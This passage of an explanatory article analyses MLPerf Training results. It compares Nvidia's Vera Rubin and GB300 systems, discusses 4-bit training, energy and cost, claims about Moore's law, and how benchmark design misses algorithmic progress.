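| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
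| FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | 128 | 1.4× |

Vera Rubin's claimed speedup of "up to 2x" applies only to DeepSeek-V3, and the other six tasks gained 40–60%. Faster communication between GPUs is a likely reason for the larger gain. Each Vera Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 trillion bytes per second with others in its rack, twice as much as a GB300 GPU, and DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, puts a heavy load on those links. But GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 are also mixture-of-experts models, and they gained much less. The DeepSeek-V3 comparison also used at least eight times as many chips as any other, so these results don't show how much of its larger gain came from the model and how much from the scale.

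The gains may also change as the software matures. Nvidia says it has since reduced Vera Rubin's times on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS and DLRMv4 with newer software, but MLCommons has not verified those runs. GB300 had already been through earlier rounds of tuning, so a first comparison may understate what the new hardware can do.

Peak speed is a poor guide to training time, even within one chip generation. GB200 and GB300 have about the same peak rate with 8-bit numbers, but a system with 8,192 GB300 chips trained DeepSeek-V3 1.65 times as fast as one with 8,192 GB200 chips. Nvidia attributes GB300's general advantage to more memory and a larger power budget. With more memory, a system can divide the model among fewer chips, which reduces communication. It can also store intermediate results that it would otherwise have to discard and recompute. Different companies ran the two systems, however,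 so the chips may not account for the whole difference.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

A Blackwell Ultra GPU's peak arithmetic rate is about three times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers also use less memory and move faster between chips. The speed-up for a whole run is smaller because only some of the work uses 4 bits, mainly the large matrix multiplications. If those multiplications took 60% of the time and became three times as fast, the whole run would be 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/3), or about 1.7, times as fast.

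The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To cover the range of values in a model, the software divides the values into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each. Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.03. With a scale factor of 0.005, it becomes 6, the largest number available. A weight of 0.012 in the same block becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.010, an error of 17%. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 values. MXFP4, the open format that AMD uses, has blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors, so its rounding is generally coarser.

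Training still works despite such errors because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel. The software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. Without that copy, an update that changed the weight above by 0.00001 would be lost to rounding, and the model would stop learning.

In v6.0, 64 of the 227 results used 4-bit numbers, 39 in Nvidia's format and 25 in AMD's, according to What The Chip Happened. This makes chips harder to compare. AMD reports a 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B fine-tuning from v5.0 to v6.0, but over that year it moved from the MI300X chip to the MI355X, from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and to newer software. The figure is a fair measure of what an AMD customer gained, but it combines the effects of all three changes.

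The quality target discourages the use of formats that are too coarse, because rounding errors that slow learning raise C, and a run that never reaches the target has no valid time. Mattson and colleagues gave this as a reason to time complete training runs. They cited experiments in which low-precision training matched ordinary training at first and fell behind only after tens of epochs, and some formats never caught up. Such late failures might not appear in today's short pretraining tasks, so a valid 4-bit result on the fine-tuning task is stronger evidence that the format works than one on a pretraining task.

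### Energy and price

Power measurement is optional in MLPerf Training, but chip-minutes give a rough idea of how energy use changes with scale. On Llama 2 70B fine-tuning in v6.0, eight GB300 chips took 5.6 minutes and 512 took 0.40 minutes. The larger system had 64 times as many chips but was only 14 times as fast, so it used about 4.6 times as many chip-minutes. Energy use would rise by the same factor if every chip drew constant power. The actual increase may be smaller because chips draw less power while they wait for data, but a larger system also has to power more network equipment.

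A slower chip can use less energy. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, ran the same fine-tuning task on two related Nvidia chips, the GH200 in the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer and the H200 in HPE servers. At equal chip counts, the GH200 took 30–35% longer but used 2–5% less energy per run, because it drew about 510 watts against the H200's 700. KRAI concludes that this power difference largely explains the difference in speed. The measurements exclude energy used for cooling and the rest of the data centre.

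MLPerf results do not include a price because, as Mattson and colleagues explain, no common measure of cost works for rented machines, purchased machines and prototypes. The first two rounds offered an optional "cloud scale" figure for cloud systems, based on their processors, memory and accelerators. This figure closely tracked rental costs at three large providers. Otherwise, buyers have to combine the chip count and time with prices they find themselves. At equal rent per chip-hour, the 10,240-chip GB300 run would cost 1.7 times as much as the 1,024-chip run. Vera Rubin would be cheaper than GB300 for DeepSeek-V3 at 1,024 chips if its rent were less than 1.94 times that of GB300. For the reinforcement-learning task, its rent would have to be less than about 1.4 times that of GB300.

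## What the results show about hardware and algorithmic progress

Because MLPerf has run since 2018, writers often use it to argue that training speed outpaces Moore's law, that models outgrow hardware, or that the results track algorithmic progress. Supporting these claims requires comparable results over several years, which are scarce because chip counts and tasks keep changing.

### Training speed and Moore's law

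Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Comparisons with MLPerf treat it as a rate of improvement, equal to a factor of 1.41 per year. It matters whether the improvement is in a chip or a whole system, because a company can double a system's speed by buying more chips.

According to Stanford's AI Index (2021), the fastest MLPerf time for training an image classifier on ImageNet fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020. That is a factor of 7.9 in 19 months, compared with 1.7 under Moore's law. But these times are for whole systems, and the AI Index notes that the amount of hardware rose dramatically. Nvidia's 2018 entry used 640 V100 GPUs, and Google's 2020 entry used 4,096 TPUs, or 6.4 times as many chips. Speed per chip therefore rose by a factor of about 1.2, which is below the Moore's law rate.

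The 47-second time may be a mistake. *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar et al., Google, 2020) reports times of 16 to 28 seconds for four MLPerf models on those 4,096 chips. The slowest was ResNet-50, the image classifier, at 28 seconds, which is 0.47 minutes. With that time, the gain per chip is about 2.1, slightly above Moore's law. The gain per system is huge with either time, but whether the gain per chip exceeds Moore's law depends on which time is correct.

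In its November 2025 announcement of the v5.1 results, which insideHPC reprinted, MLCommons similarly reported that performance on two generative AI tasks had improved since v5.0 by more than Moore's law predicts. These must be Llama 3.1 405B pretraining and Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, since the other generative tasks were new in v5.1. The accompanying chart plots each task against a Moore's law line that starts when the task entered the suite, but the caption does not specify whether performance is per chip or per system.

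On these two tasks, performance per chip also improved by more than the factor of 1.16 that Moore's law predicts for the five months. Nvidia's best fine-tuning time fell from 0.56 to 0.40 minutes, a factor of 1.4, with 512 GPUs in both rounds. On Llama 3.1 405B, the best time on Blackwell GPUs fell from 27.3 minutes with 2,496 chips to 10 minutes with 5,120, a 1.33-fold reduction in chip-minutes. Part of the gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia first used in v5.1, and the fine-tuning entry also moved to a newer chip.

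The next seven months look quite different. The table compares the fastest times Nvidia lists for v5.1 and v6.0. Moore's law predicts a speed-up of 1.22 over this period.

| Task | v5.1 (Nov 2025) | v6.0 (June 2026) | Speed-up | Change in chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min on 5,120 chips | 7.07 min on 8,192 | 1.41 | +13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min on 512 | 4.46 min on 1,024 | 1.17 | +72% |
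| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 0.40 min on 512 | 0.40 min on 512 | 1.00 | 0% |
| FLUX.1 | 12.5 min on 1,152 | 17.1 min on 512 | 0.73 | −39% |
| DLRM-dcnv2 | 0.71 min on 64 | 0.67 min on 64 | 1.06 | −6% |

Only Llama 3.1 405B's training time improved faster than Moore's law, and it did so with 60% more chips. FLUX.1's fastest run was slower than the previous round's because nobody entered as large a system, but it used 39% fewer chip-minutes. A chart of record times would show the slowdown and miss the drop in chip-minutes.

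Performance per chip improves in bursts, so the measured rate of progress can depend on the interval chosen. Between v4.0 and v4.1, five months apart in 2024, the best time improved by a factor of 1.26 on Llama 2 fine-tuning and 1.23 on the graph task, according to AIwire (2024). Both gains exceed Moore's law, though these are also records for whole systems. Comparing across a full chip generation gives a steadier measure. Vera Rubin's first results came a year after those of GB300, and its gains of 1.4 to 2 times per GPU match or exceed a year of Moore's law.

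Even per-chip comparisons are affected by how much silicon each GPU contains. A Blackwell GPU has two large pieces of silicon in one package, while the older H100 has one. Some of the gain per GPU therefore comes from each GPU having more silicon and using more power.

### Why record times jump when a task changes

Dina Genkina, the computing and hardware editor of IEEE Spectrum, makes the second claim in a 2025 article, *AI Model Growth Outpaces Hardware Improvements*. She bases it on a pattern in MLPerf's record times. Better hardware lowers the best time on a language-model task over several rounds, then a larger model replaces the old one and the best time rises again.

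The pattern was clear when Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-3. The table shows the fastest times in selected rounds, taken from Nvidia's announcements of its results.

| Round | Task | Minutes | Chips | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3.0 (June 2023) | GPT-3 175B | 10.9 | 3,584 | 39,100 |
| v3.1 (Nov 2023) | GPT-3 175B | 3.9 | 10,752 | 41,900 |
| v4.0 (June 2024) | GPT-3 175B | 3.4 | 11,616 | 39,500 |
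| v5.0 (June 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 20.8 | 8,192 | 170,400 |
| v5.1 (Nov 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 5,120 | 51,200 |
| v6.0 (June 2026) | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.07 | 8,192 | 57,900 |
| v6.0 (June 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2.02 | 8,192 | 16,500 |

The best time rose sixfold from v4.0 to v5.0, when a Llama task replaced the GPT-3 task. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The GPT-3 task trained 175 billion parameters on about 1.3 billion tokens, which required about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The Llama task trains 405 billion parameters on 2.6 to 4.0 billion tokens, which requires about 6 to 10 × 10²¹. The new task therefore requires about five to seven times as much computation, which is enough to explain the increase.

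On a logarithmic scale, less than half of that increase came from model size. The rest came from the number of tokens, which depends on the task force's choice of checkpoint and quality target. With a looser target, the increase could have been much smaller for the same model. The largest system had also shrunk. In *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, Genkina's earlier article on v5.0, Kenneth Leach of HPE attributes the smaller systems to better GPUs and networks. His team once needed 16 servers to pretrain language models and now needs four. This reduction is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware is falling behind.

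DeepSeek-V3 breaks the pattern. It has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but its best time in v6.0 was 3.5 times shorter on the same number of GPUs, mainly because a mixture of experts does far less arithmetic per token. The chips also differed slightly. A jump in either direction mostly reflects a change in the amount of work, which the working group decides. Such a jump can show that the new task takes more or less computation than the old one, but not how fast real models are growing.

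Full training runs are better evidence for that, and they partly support Genkina's claim. By the same rule of thumb, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 and Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ in 2024. That is a 120-fold rise in about four years, or roughly threefold a year. No single chip improved that fast, so developers made up most of the difference by using more chips.

DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, took less than a tenth as much computation to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations. That is less than three times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B from two years earlier, so the growth in training computation from 2020 to 2024 is a poor guide to what followed, at least at one leading company.

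### What measured times add to datasheets

Estimates of long-run hardware trends usually rely on manufacturers' specification sheets rather than MLPerf. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research organisation Epoch AI, used them to study 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 and found that peak performance in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years. Epoch later reported the same doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic, or growth of 36% a year. Both trends are per chip, so larger systems do not inflate them, and both span many chip generations.

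A chip's peak rate is only an upper limit on its speed in training. Epoch AI cites earlier work that puts utilisation in AI training at 20% to 70%, so two chips with the same peak could differ more than threefold in the speed they achieve. Neither the trend nor the utilisation range is based on MLPerf results.

The gap between peak and actual speed is also likely to change over time, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch found that memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory) doubled about every four years. At the rates it measured, peak arithmetic speed would rise elevenfold in eight years, but bandwidth only fourfold. Trends in datasheet peak speed don't include the time that chips then spend waiting for data.

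Lower precision makes peak figures even harder to interpret. Epoch estimates that, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, 16-bit tensor arithmetic (matrix multiplication on specialised circuits) is on average about 8 times as fast, 8-bit integer arithmetic about 13 times and 4-bit integer arithmetic about 18 times. Switching formats can therefore look like several years of hardware progress. A timed training run at least tests whether the model still learns at the lower precision.

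A chip's peak speed can overstate how much faster it trains models. When Nvidia announced Vera Rubin in January 2026, it listed a peak of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training, about 2.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in GB300 systems. The gains measured in v6.1 were smaller on every task, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

Measured times are also hard to interpret because they partly reflect the skill of the engineers. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh et al., 2026) criticises MLPerf and similar benchmarks for publishing outcomes without explanations. A result shows which system was fastest, but not whether memory, communication or arithmetic slowed the others. Submitters publish their final settings but not their failed trials, so readers can't tell whether two systems were tuned equally well.

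The Cornell researchers tested how much such choices matter on Nvidia A100 GPUs and Google TPUs. In their most striking comparison, the best configuration they found for one training framework was up to three times slower than the best for another on identical hardware. That gap is bigger than the one between GB300 and Vera Rubin. MLPerf entries probably differ less, since manufacturers' specialists tune many of them and choose the software. But a trend in MLPerf times still reflects both better chips and better use of them. The researchers' alternative is to publish a detailed timeline of each run, from which people can later calculate new measures. A timeline is more informative than a single time, but contributors get access to a workload's raw timelines only after supplying one themselves.

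### Why the closed division misses most algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given quality, through better models, data or training methods. The closed division's rules are designed to compare machines, so they exclude nearly all such improvements.

The rules fix the model, data and training method, apart from a few settings. MLCommons also adjusts for unusually fast convergence, which cancels the gain from any run that needs fewer epochs than the reference. The remaining gains come mostly from running the same calculation faster, with small savings from a well-chosen batch size.

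Algorithmic improvements enter the results when the working group changes the rules, as it did when it allowed LARS, or adopts a newer model. But a new model starts a new series of results. DeepSeek-V3's design needs much less arithmetic than Llama 3.1 405B's, but their MLPerf times can't show how much computation it saves at equal quality, because the two tasks have different tokenizers, starting points and targets.

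DAWNBench did not have these restrictions and let competitors choose the model and method. The AI Index reports that the lowest cost of reaching DAWNBench's ImageNet target fell from about $1,100 in October 2017 to $7.43 in 2020, a factor of almost 150. It credits both better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing, but the figures do not separate the two.

MLPerf's open division has the same weakness, since its entries can differ in both hardware and method. HPE's three runs of Llama 3.1 405B on one rack are an exception, but their gain came from settings that suit a small system, not from a general advance in training methods.

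### AlgoPerf and broader estimates

Unlike MLPerf, MLCommons' AlgoPerf benchmark compares training algorithms on fixed hardware. Every competitor uses a server with eight V100 GPUs to train the same eight combinations of model and dataset, which cover tasks including image classification, speech recognition, translation and medical scan reconstruction. Competitors may change only the training algorithm, meaning the rule that turns gradients into updates and the procedure for choosing its settings. As in MLPerf, the score depends on the time needed to reach a quality target, so an algorithm that needs fewer updates gains nothing if each update takes too long.

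The first competition, whose results MLCommons published in August 2024, had two contests. In one, competitors could try several settings for each task. Distributed Shampoo won, training models about 28% faster than the baseline, a well-tuned version of the standard Adam algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different parameters in a layer vary together. In the other, the algorithm had to work without human tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW won, training about 8% faster than the baseline. It replaces the usual planned decline in the learning rate with a running average of the parameters.

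These are modest gains for an area that researchers have worked on for years. Broader estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts scores from many capability tests on a common scale and compares models' positions on that scale with their training compute. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of almost 13 during the 17 months that GPT-3 was in the MLPerf suite, and the closed-division times would have reflected almost none of that improvement.

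The 28% and sixfold-a-year figures are compatible because they measure different things. AlgoPerf holds the model and data fixed and compares entries with a baseline at one point in time. Ho and colleagues count anything that makes a model more capable for the same training computation, including cleaner data, better architectures and improved fine-tuning. AlgoPerf's models are also small enough to train on eight old GPUs, so a method that helps mainly at large scale would score poorly. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the recent gains came from something other than the update rule.

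Kaplan, of Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion in the same December 2026 article, stating that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This carries weight because Anthropic knows how much computation its own models used. Kaplan also says that public estimates have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent models, they will tend to underestimate the efficiency gains, so Ho's figure may be too low. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it to find better algorithms.

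### Who takes part

Companies choose whether to enter MLPerf, and with which systems and tasks, so the results are not a random sample of AI training. Companies also have little reason to publish a result that makes their product look bad. Genkina notes that Google entered its TPUs only in the image-generation task in v5.0. Google did not submit to v5.1. AMD and Nvidia were the only v5.1 submitters that sell AI accelerators of their own design, so Amazon, Huawei and Cerebras were also absent.

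According to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's results page, Nvidia's share of closed-division submissions in v6.1 was 80%, so a trend across all results is largely a trend in Nvidia's products. The results also leave out most of the laboratories that train the most capable models, along with their private training runs, which would be the best evidence of how well large systems work in practice.

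In MLPerf's defence, submitters publish their code, rivals review it, and participation is growing. The number of submitting organisations rose from 17 in v4.1 to 20 in v5.1 and 24 in v6.0, according to AIwire, insideHPC and MLCommons. The v5.1 round covered 65 systems with 12 kinds of accelerator and had 86% more multi-server entries than a year earlier.

Open code and review help readers trust an individual result, but they don't make the set of results representative. More submitters don't necessarily mean a greater variety of chips. Koparkar lists 19 Nvidia partners in v6.1, including Google Cloud, Dell, Oracle and the University of Florida. Their entries show how the same family of chips performs when different organisations run it, which helps buyers choose a server or cloud provider but adds little information about rival chips.

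Selection affects some comparisons more than others. Two systems with the same number of chips, on the same task in the same round, can be compared no matter who else took part. A record time depends only on the fastest entry, so missing entries can only make the record too slow. Averages and spreads are affected most. The AI Index observed that early ImageNet times had become shorter and less varied, and linked this to more widely shared knowledge of large-scale training. The same narrowing would appear if organisations with slower systems had stopped entering.
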